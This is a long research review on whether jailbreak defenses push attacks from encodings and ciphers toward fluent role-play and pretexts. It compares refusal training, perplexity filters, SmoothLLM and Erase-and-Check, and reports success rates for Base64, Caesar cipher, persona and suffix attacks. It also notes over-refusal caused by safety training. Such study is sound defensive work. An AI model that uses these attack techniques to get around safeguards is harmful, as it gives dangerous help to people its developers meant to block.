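# Do Safety Defenses Shift Attacks Toward Compositional and Semantic Strategies?

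## The claim and how a shift in attacks could be measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of text, some of which covers weapons, fraud and malicious software. Developers train the models to refuse to help with such things and often put filters around them. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Developers updated their models in response, and this back-and-forth has continued since.

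Many people who study jailbreaks say attackers once had success by disguising the text of a request, for instance with a cipher, deliberate misspellings, or Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In this account, developers learned to block disguised text, and the attacks that still work either give a false purpose in fluent language or combine several techniques. Franco (2026) makes a recent version of this claim in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. Franco, who runs a security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran hundreds of thousands of automated attacks on three of Anthropic's Claude models. Fixed disguises and templates almost never worked, and Franco concluded that the remaining weakness is "contextual, not lexical", meaning that attacks succeed through the story around a request rather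 than its spelling.

Whether this account is right matters to anyone choosing data for adversarial training, which means training a model or a filter on attacks so that it resists them. A team can collect and label only a limited number of attacks. Suppose it has spent months on encoded requests and finds that nearly all the jailbreaks that still succeed use role-play or a false pretext. Attackers may have switched from encodings to pretexts, in which case the work gave less protection than the fall in encoded attacks suggests, and the next narrow fix will probably have the same result. Or encoded attacks may have stopped working while pretexts work exactly as well as before, in which case the team has kept all the protection it gained and can treat pretexts as a separate problem. Or the newest model may accept pretexts more often than the old one did, for reasons unrelated to encodings.

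Training against pretexts also carries a greater risk of over-refusal, the refusal of legitimate requests because they resemble harmful ones, than training against ciphers. Few ordinary customers write to a chatbot in cipher, so a model that refuses ciphers will rarely refuse a legitimate request. But a nurse who asks about dangerous doses of a drug may write exactly the same sentence as an impostor.

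### Where a defense can act

Developers can defend a model by changing the model itself or by screening its inputs and outputs. In refusal training, they train the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. A guard classifier is a separate model that screens the user's message, the main model's answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) describes such safeguards as layers around a core model, with classifiers such as Llama Guard in a central role.

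A disguise that defeats one layer may do nothing to another. An input screen checks only the typed message, so one that cannot decode Base64 will pass a Base64 request that the larger model behind it can understand. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) made this point early and argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. An output screen can catch encoded requests more easily because the answer often comes back in plain language, unless the attacker gets the answer encoded too. With a pretext, both the message and the answer are readable, so the classifier must instead judge whether the stated purpose is believable, or whether the content is too dangerous for any purpose.

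These layers are hard to tell apart from the outside. Franco's attacking programs received only the models' text output, and one of the three models, Fable 5, returned nothing for about 44% of the prompts in the main comparison. It is unclear from the counts whether the model or a filter stopped those attempts.

### Three families of attack

Picture a bakery whose chatbot has orders to keep the recipe for its lemon cake secret.

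Surface obfuscation changes the spelling, script or encoding of a request but not its meaning. For example, a customer who wants the recipe might write the request in Morse code or replace some of its letters with digits.

Semantic reframing hides or excuses the aim of a request by changing its stated purpose, role, setting or wording while keeping the language fluent. The customer might claim to be a new apprentice checking for allergens, or ask for a short story in which a baker recites the recipe to a grandchild.

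A compositional attack can stack several techniques in one prompt, such as writing the apprentice's story in Morse code. It can also split the request into parts that look harmless alone, such as asking about the ingredients on Monday, the quantities on Tuesday and the oven on Wednesday.

Researchers usually sort attacks more finely than this, and their categories overlap. Giarrusso and colleagues group attacks by how they get past safeguards, using seven families that include impersonation, persuasion, obfuscation and goal conflict. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey since extended to cover work through 2026, groups attacks by how the attacker produces the prompt, so its "human-crafted semantic attacks" include both ciphers and role-play. Under that scheme, a rise in "semantic" attacks could consist entirely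 of ciphers, so the definitions behind a count need checking before it can be used as evidence for or against the claim.

### Why safety training fails

Wei and colleagues proposed two ways that safety training fails, and these give a theoretical reason to expect some shift of this kind.

They called one of them competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these aims can conflict. An attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying an instruction that looks harmless, or writing a continuation that is very unlikely given the training text. The model has learned to avoid both, and sometimes that learning outweighs the safety training. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a harmful request presented as an innocent educational question, which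 the model answers because its training to be helpful outweighs its training to be safe.

The other is mismatched generalization. A model's general training covers a far larger and more varied body of text than its safety training. From web pages and code it may learn to read Base64, while nearly every example of a refusal it has seen answers a request in ordinary prose. The model can then follow a harmful request written in Base64 because its safety training doesn't cover that format. The attack also requires that the model can read the format, so a weaker model may be safe simply because it cannot. Wei and colleagues saw this in 2023, when GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to follow Base64 requests that GPT-4 answered.

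Mismatched generalization and competing objectives should respond differently to hardening. A developer can fix a mismatch one format at a time by adding training examples, though a more capable successor may be able to process formats that nobody has thought to cover. Competing objectives look harder to remove. Wei and colleagues traced them to what the training rewards, since even safety training includes terms that keep the model close to its original behavior, and argued that neither more data nor a larger model would resolve the conflict. If encodings rely mostly on mismatched generalization and pretexts mostly on competing objectives, then years of hardening should make encodings less effective while pretexts continue to work, even if no attacker changes technique.

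This is still a hypothesis. The 2025 taxonomy calls it prominent but says the reasons for these failures remain poorly understood. Wei and colleagues had no access to the inner workings of GPT-4 or Claude and described their confirmation as indirect. The two failures also don't match the attack families exactly. Wei and colleagues put synonyms, split-up words and requests for unusual kinds of web article under mismatched generalization, and some of those read as fluent English. A pretext may succeed because the safety data never included anything like it, in which case more data would help.

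### A family's share of successes

The claim concerns the mix of successful attacks, and simple arithmetic describes that mix. For each family, take the number of attempts, *n*, and multiply it by the attack success rate (ASR), *p*, which here means the share of attempts that obtain a harmful answer. The product is the family's number of successes. Its share is that product divided by the sum of the same products over all families:

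share of family *i* = (*nᵢ* × *pᵢ*) ÷ Σⱼ (*nⱼ* × *pⱼ*)

Any of the terms can change the share, including terms that belong to other families. If 100 encoded attempts succeed 40% of the time and 100 reframed attempts succeed 30% of the time, reframing accounts for 30 of the 70 successes, or 43%. Suppose a developer then hardens the model against encodings and cuts their success rate to 5%. Encodings yield 5 successes, reframing still yields 30, and reframing's share doubles to 86%. Someone who looked only at successful attacks would see a large shift toward semantic strategies, even though attackers made the same attempts as before and total successes halved.

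This is attrition, in which a blocked technique drops out of the successes while the others work as well as before. Displacement means that attackers move their effort to another technique because a defense blocked the one they were using. If all 200 attempts in the example go to reframing, successes rise to 60, which restores 25 of the 35 successes that the hardening had prevented. The table adds two variations, also with invented numbers.

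| Case | Encoded successes | Reframed successes | Total | Reframing's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before hardening | 100 × 40% = 40 | 100 × 30% = 30 | 70 | 43% |
| Hardened, nobody moves (attrition) | 100 × 5% = 5 | 100 × 30% = 30 | 35 | 86% |
| Hardened, everybody moves (displacement) | 0 | 200 × 30% = 60 | 60 | 100% |
| No hardening, but a new model accepts pretexts more often | 100 × 40% = 40 | 100 × 60% = 60 | 100 | 60% |
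| Hardened, and the training also weakens pretexts | 100 × 5% = 5 | 100 × 20% = 20 | 25 | 80% |

In the last row, reframing succeeds less often than it did at the start, yet its share has nearly doubled, so a high share is not a sign of growing danger. The column of totals matters more to a defender, and displacement accounts for the whole increase from 35 to 60 successes. Each attempt that moves from encoding to reframing adds 0.25 expected successes, the difference between 30% and 5%. Displacement would cancel the entire benefit of the defense only if reframing succeeded 35% of the time across all 200 attempts. Even when every attacker in the example switches, there are 10 fewer successes than at the start, because the attackers have lost a better option.

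In Franco's tests of Opus 4.8, the oldest of the three models, 70% of all attempts used fixed templates, because Franco applied six of them to each of 7,826 harmful requests. Those attempts produced 80 of the 1,315 confirmed successes, or 6%. If every attack family had been given the same number of attempts, the templates' share would have been below 1%. This is strong evidence that a fixed prompt rarely works against these models, but weaker evidence about encodings in particular, because the template group mixes Base64 and ciphers with role-play scripts and encyclopedia-style framing, which did poorly too.

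The same study includes an example of the share of successes changing because the models changed. Franco ran two attack families in full against all three models, with 7,826 attempts per family against each model. In one family, an attacking model kept rewriting its prompt in response to the target's answers. In the other, it made a single persuasive rewrite. Single-shot persuasion accounted for 26% of the pooled successes against Opus 4.8, 8% against Fable 5 and 47% against Fable 5.1. Franco had set the number of attempts in advance, so these changes did not come from attackers switching technique. Part of the last increase may come from the newer attacking model Franco used for the Fable 5.1 round, and Franco considers the direction of the change better supported than its size. Persuasion succeeded in 0.42% of attempts against Fable 5, which is also evidence against reading competing objectives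 too strictly, because at least one release kept the success rate of a large set of fluent, reframed requests close to zero.

Criminologists have studied for decades whether locks, cameras and street lighting just move crime elsewhere, and they have found less of this displacement than is commonly assumed. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of crime-prevention projects and judged displacement to be the exception. Where it did occur, it was on average smaller than the gain from the project, and sometimes crime also fell outside the project's target. These findings are a good reason to measure displacement before assuming it, but a poor guide to its size among jailbreakers. Most of the evidence concerns crime moving from place to place, and a jailbreaker can try a second phrasing within seconds, or copy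 one from a website, far more easily than a burglar can find another house.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Successful jailbreaks alone cannot show whether a defense has shifted attacks, because attrition and displacement leave a similar record of many successful pretexts and few successful ciphers. Under attrition, people keep trying ciphers about as often as before but fail, whereas under displacement they stop trying ciphers and try more pretexts. A study therefore has to record both failed and successful attempts, by attack family, before and after a defense is introduced. Giarrusso and colleagues report attempts and successes for each family from a red-teaming exercise (an authorized attempt to break a model's safeguards in order to find their weaknesses), but their figures cover one model at one time, so they give each family's share without showing whether it changed.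 Franco also reports attempts, but those reflect the design of the experiment and could not have shown displacement.

Measuring the effect of changes in the models requires a different test, which keeps the attacks fixed and varies the system. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It applied 11 published attack methods to the same 60 harmful questions and ran the results against 12 models from the Llama and GPT series in order of release. Success rates generally fell on newer models, most clearly within a single model family. But small models sometimes resisted better than large ones, because they could not follow a complicated prompt well enough to produce a usable answer. Growing capability can therefore raise the success rate of elaborate attacks, and with it their share, even when defenses play no part.

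When a rerun of a published attack succeeds less often on a newer model, the cause is unclear because the model differs from its predecessor in size, general training and refusal training. The developer may also have trained on the published attack, and a slightly altered version might still work. Testing one model with and without a defense isolates the effect of that defense, but testing whether altered attacks still work requires an adaptive attacker, one who knows or learns which defense is in place and adjusts to it. An adaptive attacker is also needed to measure displacement, which is a change in what attackers do and so can't be measured with a fixed list of old prompts. The cleanest experiment would randomly assign skilled attackers to a hardened or an unhardened version of the same model, let them choose their own methods, and log every attempt. Displacement would be a difference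 in what the two groups try, while spillover from the training would be a difference in the success rate of methods nobody had trained against.

All of this assumes that success rates from different attacks are comparable, and often they are not. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison on Llama 2, a 2023 model, in which one attack counted as successful if a scorer could find a harmful answer among 392 responses, while the rival attack got a single response. If each response has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%, so the difference in counting can produce a gap that large by itself. The same caution applies to Franco's table, where one "attempt" by the rewriting attack is a whole search with several prompts and one "attempt" by persuasion is a single message.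 The two success rates fairly measure what each method achieves per harmful request, but they do not compare the methods prompt for prompt.

The judge, usually another language model that decides whether an answer was harmful, brings in errors of its own. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured rate will then on average be

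TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that both fail half the time, scored by a judge that is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. The same distortion can arise between attack families, and Huang and colleagues found signs of it. Methods that restate, break up or repeatedly rewrite a request tend to drift from the original question, so the model complies but answers something else. A lenient judge counts this as a jailbreak. On 330 hand-labeled answers, one benchmark's judge caught nearly every real success, but fewer than a quarter of the answers it flagged were real successes. Such errors inflate the measured success of the same attack families that should rank highest if the claim is true. They may also inflate some older attacks, since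 Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that prompts with strings of nonsense characters produce confused answers that judges mistake for compliance.

### What the published attacks leave out

Most of what outsiders know about jailbreaks comes from papers, which are a selected sample. Researchers test new attacks on current models and usually publish only the ones that work, so the literature supplies the successes in the formula but leaves out most of the attempts. Suppose researchers tried ciphers and pretexts in equal numbers every year and published whatever worked on the current models. Once developers had blocked ciphers, papers on them would become rare, and the field would appear to move to semantic attacks even though researchers were still trying both equally often.

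The selection also affects the published numbers. When Huang and colleagues reran the 11 methods under one strict standard, several scored well below their original reports. Some of the gap comes from looser judging in those reports, and some may arise because people publish their best result and scores tend to fall when someone else repeats the test. Papers showing that a cipher still works are subject to the same selection, since their authors could choose the cipher and the model.

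The published history does not show a steady move from garbled text to fluent persuasion. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) describe blunt commands to ignore earlier instructions, then personas and role-play, then machine-generated suffixes that worked across many models, and only later disguises of format, such as pictures made of typed characters, along with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. In this account, role-play came before the disguises. Peng and colleagues see a "paradigm shift" in 2025 and 2026 toward attacks run by autonomous AI agents and attacks on a model's step-by-step reasoning. That is a change in who writes the prompts and what they target, which is separate from whether they rely on spelling or meaning. Brodt and colleagues add that any particular jailbreak becomes less effective as vendors update their models and filters.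 That decay is enough to make each year's papers focus on a new kind of attack, whether or not anyone outside the research community has changed what they type.

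## Filters for garbled text and the fluent prompts they miss

In July 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues showed that a program could automatically find suffixes that made a chatbot answer harmful requests. These suffixes were a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. They caused more alarm than handwritten jailbreaks because a computer could generate them without limit, and because a suffix found on a freely downloadable model often worked on commercial ones too. The suffix adds noise to the request rather than encoding it, so the request itself stays in plain English, but hardly any ordinary customer would type the resulting text. Defenders could exploit this, and by early October researchers had published at least four papers on defenses that did.

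### Scoring how odd a text is

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Perplexity turns those probabilities into a measure of how surprising a whole text is. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, calculated it with GPT-2, a small early model, using the standard formula:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

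Here x is a text of t tokens, and p is the probability the model gave each token, given the tokens before it. The formula averages the logarithms of those probabilities, flips the sign and undoes the logarithm. If every token had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20, and at 1 in 1,000 it would be 1,000. A perplexity filter computes this number for a prompt and blocks the prompt if the number is above a threshold. This relies on the assumption that hostile text is harder to predict than the text honest users write.

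The assumption was right for optimized suffixes. Alon and Kamfonas generated about 1,400 attack prompts, and nearly 90% of them had a perplexity above 1,000. But some harmless prompts scored even higher, especially computer code, mathematics, languages other than English and very short phrases. Prompts with a suffix tend to be long, so they trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together, which removed most of the false alarms. In the final test, it caught 355 of 359 suffix attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks that people had written by hand.

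That early test is a small example of attrition. Handwritten prompts made up 6% of the attacks that went into the classifier and 85% of those that got through (23 of 27), although no attacker had changed technique. A model might still have refused some of the prompts that got through.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested the filter against an attacker who knows about it. At most 1% of ordinary suffix attacks passed the filter. The researchers then changed the attacker's search to reward low perplexity as well as a harmful answer, but the search could not achieve both. A moderate reward for low perplexity got nearly all the prompts past a simple filter, but only about 20% past one that scored the text ten tokens at a time. With a larger reward, the suffix worked no better than no suffix.

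The filters also flagged between 6% and 9% of ordinary instructions on average. Jain and colleagues thought this was too many for a service to reject, and suggested passing flagged prompts to other defenses.

### Random edits and a majority vote

Optimized suffixes are also fragile. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that randomly changing a tenth of a suffix's characters was often enough to cut its success rate from 98% to about 1% on Vicuna, an open model. Their defense makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge labels each answer as harmful or safe. The user gets one of the harmful answers if more than half are harmful, and one of the safe answers otherwise. With more than six copies, the defense brought the success rate of suffix attacks below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama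 2.

Robey and colleagues also proved a guarantee, on one condition. They call a suffix *k*-unstable if the jailbreak fails whenever *k* or more of its characters change, and works otherwise. Let α be the probability that a single altered copy gets a safe answer. With N copies, the probability that the user gets a safe answer is then

Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

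where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. This is the chance that at least half the copies come out safe. With ten copies, an α of 80% gives a safe answer 99.4% of the time, but an α of 30% gives one only 15% of the time. Voting makes good odds better and bad odds worse.

α depends on where the edits land. The average attack prompt for Llama 2 in these tests had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Editing 10% of the prompt changes 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If five changes are enough to break the suffix, nearly every copy is safe. If it takes 17, 16 edits can't make any copy safe, so α is zero and no protection is guaranteed. Role-play prompts are closer to the second case, because a model can follow a story with a typo in every line.

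Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the condition on two 2023 models and found that it rarely holds, even for suffixes. Attacks succeeded gradually less often as more characters were changed. On Llama 2, about six random swaps brought the success rate of suffix attacks down to 5%, and the fitted curve levels off slightly above 1%. They proposed a weaker condition, under which an attack may still succeed with some small probability ε after *k* changes, and derived a weaker guarantee from it. They also found that prompts from PAIR, an automated attack in which one model writes fluent prompts against another, take more changes to disrupt than suffixes do. Neither proof covers an attacker who adapts the text to the defense, though Robey and colleagues tried one such attack and found it no stronger than the ordinary kind.

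Robey and colleagues had already found a difference between gibberish and fluent text when they tested SmoothLLM. It cut the success of suffix attacks on Vicuna roughly a hundredfold, but only halved PAIR's success on Vicuna and GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, however, it cut PAIR's success by a factor of 29, so character edits can sometimes disrupt a fluent attack. Across four models, SmoothLLM reduced PAIR's success by an average of 60%, compared with 32% for a perplexity filter.

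The defense needs several runs of the model for every request, and its edits damage harmless prompts too. On a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. This loss led to *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024), which replaces the random characters with rewrites that keep the meaning, such as a paraphrase or a summary, and then takes a vote as before. Semantic smoothing assumes that rewording will destroy whatever makes a prompt an attack and leave a legitimate request intact. That is plausible for a string of gibberish but much less so for a false pretext, because a good paraphrase will repeat the pretext.

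### Deleting the end of the prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) takes a more direct approach called Erase-and-Check. A safety classifier first examines the whole prompt. The procedure then deletes tokens from the end one at a time, up to a limit of *d*, and runs the classifier again after each deletion. If the classifier flags any of these versions, the procedure blocks the prompt.

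The proof is short. Suppose an attacker has added no more than *d* tokens to the end of a harmful request. One of the shortened versions must then be the original request, exactly as it was before the attack. So for every added text *a* of up to *d* tokens,

detection rate on (request + *a*) ≥ detection rate on the plain request

Kumar and colleagues could therefore certify the defense without running any attacks. They measured how often the classifier recognized plain harmful requests, and those rates also hold for suffixes not yet invented. Llama 2 recognized 92% of the requests, and a smaller model trained for the task recognized 100%.

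The guarantee covers added text whether or not it is gibberish or fragile, so it also applies to a fluent 15-token excuse at the end of a plain request for a poison recipe. The proof requires that the addition be short, that it sit where the procedure deletes, and that the classifier recognize what remains as harmful. In the bakery example, suppose a customer asks for the lemon cake recipe and adds 20 tokens of junk. Deleting the junk leaves a request the classifier can recognize. If the customer instead asks for a story in which a baker recites the recipe to a grandchild, deleting the last few words leaves a slightly shorter request for the same story.

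Extending the guarantee beyond suffixes quickly takes far more computation. If the attacker can scatter up to *d* tokens anywhere in a prompt of *n* tokens, the number of versions to check grows roughly as *n* to the power *d*. Even with the small classifier, checking for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. The low rate of false alarms was also measured on easy prompts. About 97% of harmless prompts passed when Llama 2 did the checking, but ChatGPT had written those prompts, on subjects such as Halloween folklore and solar energy. A nurse's question about dangerous doses would be harder to classify, especially because each deletion gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake.

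### Fluent attacks as an answer to the filters

In October 2023, about two months after the first paper on perplexity filters, *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presented an automated attack that writes readable prompts. In the introduction, Zhu and colleagues describe perplexity filtering as an apparently simple solution to gibberish attacks, then ask what would happen if an automatic attack could write as readably as a person and get past the filter. This is direct evidence of displacement, because people working on one kind of attack turned to another and gave the defense as a reason.

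Kumar and colleagues cited this attack, and a separate one with the same name, as evidence that filters without guarantees would not last. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the growing interest in low-perplexity attacks to the number of defenses that block high-perplexity prompts.

The evidence that filters pushed attackers toward fluent prompts is good for researchers and weak for anyone else. Academics have a strong incentive to beat the latest published defense, and they use introductions to justify work they have already done. Zhu and colleagues also found that readable prompts transferred to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 better than gibberish did, at least when the attacker had few examples or only one model to work with, which would have been a reason to prefer fluent text even without filters. Ordinary jailbreakers had less need to switch,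 because they were already sharing role-play prompts before optimized suffixes appeared. The standard suffix search also took 513,000 model evaluations in tests by Jain and colleagues, which is far more trouble than copying a paragraph from a website.

A perplexity filter also does not, by itself, force an attacker to rely on meaning. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) describes perplexity as a "de facto constraint" on attacks now that such filters are established. That constraint covers only how predictable a text is, and a text can be predictable without giving a false purpose. The suffix search that Jain and colleagues adapted could not satisfy the constraint and still work, but they left open whether a more powerful search could. If one can, an attacker could keep using optimization to make the text just predictable enough to pass,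 without needing a pretext.

These filters still work on the garbled text they were designed to catch. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) studies a related problem, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email that an AI assistant will later read. A perplexity filter worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable text but poorly against one that produced readable text.

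### Six defenses against public jailbreaks

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) ran the broadest test of these defenses on fluent prompts in *Breaking the Assumptions*. They tested six defenses on six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, GitHub and Discord. Most of the prompts used role-play, invented personas, hypothetical scenarios or rewording. Before examining the results, they wrote down the assumption behind each defense and predicted what its failure would look like. The audit produced 13,800 records, of which 7,800 concern single prompts and 6,000 concern a monitor for longer conversations.

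With no defense, four of the models (Gemma 4, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo 3.1 and Qwen 3.6) refused all 100 prompts. Microsoft's Phi-4 complied with 24 and IBM's Granite 4.1 with 56. The table gives the attack success rate, which here means the share of prompts that got a harmful answer. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven such copies.

| Defense | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean of all six models |
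|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 56% | 13.3% |
| SmoothLLM | 38% | 49% | 15.2% |
| Erase-and-Check | 20% | 43% | 13.2% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 36% | 28% | 10.7% |
| Semantic smoothing | 32% | 62.5% | 16.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 11% | 52% | 11.5% |

No defense lowered the mean by more than 2.7 percentage points. The choice of model mattered far more. Granite with any of these defenses was more vulnerable to these prompts than Qwen with none.

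The perplexity filter detected nothing in 3,000 records, which are the same 100 prompts counted for six models at five thresholds. If those prompts were a random sample of public jailbreaks, zero detections would still be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 4%. The result was also nearly certain in advance, because Pratap and colleagues defined a semantic jailbreak partly as one whose perplexity falls in the range of ordinary text. It confirms on 2026 models what Alon and Kamfonas reported about handwritten prompts three years earlier.

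Pratap and colleagues tested Erase-and-Check by deleting the last 10%, 30% and 50% of each prompt, and the success rate was 13.16% every time. The classifier judged the shortened versions of a given prompt either all safe or all unsafe. If the hostile part had been at the end, deeper cuts should have begun to expose it. Length was also a problem. Half of an average prompt came to 198 tokens, so the prompts were about 400 tokens long, whereas the original tests of Erase-and-Check used requests that averaged about 16 tokens and suffixes of around 20. The identical success rates are a little suspicious, though, because three independent runs of six models would rarely give the same counts. The figures may come from one set of answers scored three times.

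Pratap and colleagues draw most attention to Phi-4, where they report that SmoothLLM caused a "14% increase" in attack success. Successes rose from 24 in 100 to 38, an increase of 14 percentage points, or 58% in relative terms. The researchers suggest that random typos disturb the wording Phi-4 learned to refuse while leaving the story intact. If so, heavier editing should make the effect larger, but they did not test this. Voting can also raise attack success, because a prompt that succeeds 70% of the time on a single try would win a vote of ten copies 85% of the time. But voting cannot explain the whole increase, because even in the worst case a vote of this kind would raise an average of 24% only to about 30%.

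The rise may be partly or wholly noise. Its p-value is about 0.03, and Pratap and colleagues made 30 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one result that strong could easily occur by chance. The rest of their data gives a stronger reason for doubt. As designed, Erase-and-Check and the perplexity filter can only block a prompt or let it pass, so neither should make a model comply more often. Yet DeepSeek-R1 went from 0% to 11% under Erase-and-Check, and Gemma 4 from 0% to 5% under the perplexity filter. Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11% under a perplexity filter that flagged nothing, although a separate rule in the same test filtered 803 of the records and may explain some of the drop. Changes of this size probably reflect chance in the models' answers, errors by the judge or differences in how the tests ran. Pratap and colleagues count 11 cases out of 30 in which a defense made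 things worse, and five of them involve these two defenses.

Self-denoised smoothing halved the attack success rate on Granite, from 56% to 28%, one large change that remains statistically significant after correction for 30 comparisons. On Phi-4, however, the success rate was 12 points higher with the same method, and 43 of the method's 600 runs ended in errors. The experiment would need to be repeated to show whether the protection is real.

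Pratap and colleagues did not adapt their prompts to the defenses, and the people who first posted the prompts online were not responding to SmoothLLM or Erase-and-Check either. The audit therefore shows that the defenses miss some attacks, but it cannot show that attackers changed strategy because of them. It also included no optimized suffixes, so it did not test whether the defenses still stop gibberish on current models. Because the prompts were public, developers may have trained on some of them, which could help explain why four models refused every prompt.

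Some newer defenses try to examine the content of a request as well as its surface. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model turn the prompt into a structured outline, rebuild the request from the outline alone and compare the result with the original. A request that hides its aim in an elaborate structure tends to lose information when it is rebuilt. Role-play often has no such structure, so a second check looks directly for harmful meaning in the original prompt. Together, the two checks cut the success rate of attacks that hide a request in code-like constructions from 15.2% to 0.1%. On JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark, the rate fell from 29.3% to 10.0%, and the defense blocked about 2% of harmless prompts.

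## Refusal training, encoded requests and persuasion

Refusal training changes the model itself, whereas perplexity filters and random edits act only on the prompt. In 2023, two groups of researchers measured how well this training worked when they put harmful requests into code, and one group also tried role-play on the same models.

### Encodings and role-play in 2023

Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from red-teaming by OpenAI and Anthropic, so the companies had already worked on refusing them. They tried 30 methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, and labeled each answer by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table gives the share of the 32 requests that got an on-topic answer, so each request counts for about three percentage points.

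| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Base64 for both request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| ROT13, which shifts each letter 13 places | 16% | 3% |
| Letters replaced with similar digits and symbols | 9% | 0% |
| Request for an encyclopedia article | 38% | 0% |
| AIM, a popular persona prompt | 75% | 0% |
| The combination that worked best on GPT-4 | 94% | 81% |

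Base64 worked mainly when it encoded both the request and the answer. On GPT-4, this succeeded for 11 of the 32 requests, compared with 3 when only the request was encoded and 2 when only the answer was. ROT13 often failed for a different reason, as neither GPT-4 nor Claude seemed able to read the cipher reliably. GPT-4 gave an unclear answer to 62% of the ROT13 requests and Claude to 91%.

Claude's results for role-play run counter to the idea that defenses shift attacks toward semantic strategies. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. Of four popular persona prompts, three never worked on Claude and the fourth worked for 3 requests. The same four prompts produced 57 successes on GPT-4. When only these prompts and Base64 are counted, Base64 accounts for 11 of 68 successes on GPT-4 but 12 of 15 on Claude. Anthropic had hardened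 Claude against a semantic attack, which left an encoding as the better option. The training also seems to have caused over-refusal, since Claude refused even a harmless request inside a persona prompt.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the three models, showed the opposite pattern. AIM succeeded for 97% of requests and Base64 for 3%, and 91% of the Base64 answers were unclear. The combined attacks also failed because the model couldn't follow them. On a second set of 317 requests that the researchers hadn't seen while designing their attacks, the strongest combination succeeded 93% of the time on GPT-4 and 87% on Claude.

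### Reading a cipher without refusing it

In *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) studied ciphers more closely. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 199 harmful requests in each of 11 subject areas, in English and Chinese. Their prompts told the model to act as a cipher expert, explained the cipher and included three sample exchanges with harmful answers. A program decoded the model's replies, and GPT-4 judged whether they were harmful. People also checked whether 50 replies per cipher were natural and relevant.

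GPT-4 gave harmful answers to none of the English requests about crime when they were written in plain text. It gave harmful answers to 73% of them when they were written in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter by a fixed number of places, and to 55% when they were written in Morse code. GPT-3.5 gave no usable replies in either encoding.

A simple product separates the two abilities involved:

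P(harmful answer) = P(model can read the request) × P(model complies, given that it can read it)

As models grow, general training makes them better at understanding encoded requests. Refusal training makes them less likely to answer the harmful requests they understand, but perhaps only for the kinds of text it includes. Dividing the share of harmful answers by the share of usable ones gives a rough estimate of how often a model answers a harmful request it has understood. For GPT-4, this is about 78% for the Caesar cipher, 68% for numeric character codes and 64% for Morse code. For GPT-3.5, it is about 78% for character codes, so the weaker model was no better at refusing requests it understood. It was safer mainly because it understood fewer requests, an accidental protection that GPT-4's greater ability removed.

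Yuan and colleagues also tested a prompt without a cipher. They told the model that the conversation was in code but wrote everything, including the sample exchanges, in ordinary language. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 70.9% of the English crime requests under this prompt, compared with 1.0% when it saw only the sample exchanges. The text was readable and normally spelled, so the assigned role must have caused much of the increase. The real cipher prompts used a similar role and similar examples, so some of their success probably had the same cause. Counting all these prompts as cipher attacks would overstate how much the attacks of 2023 depended on encoding.

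### Teaching refusals in more formats

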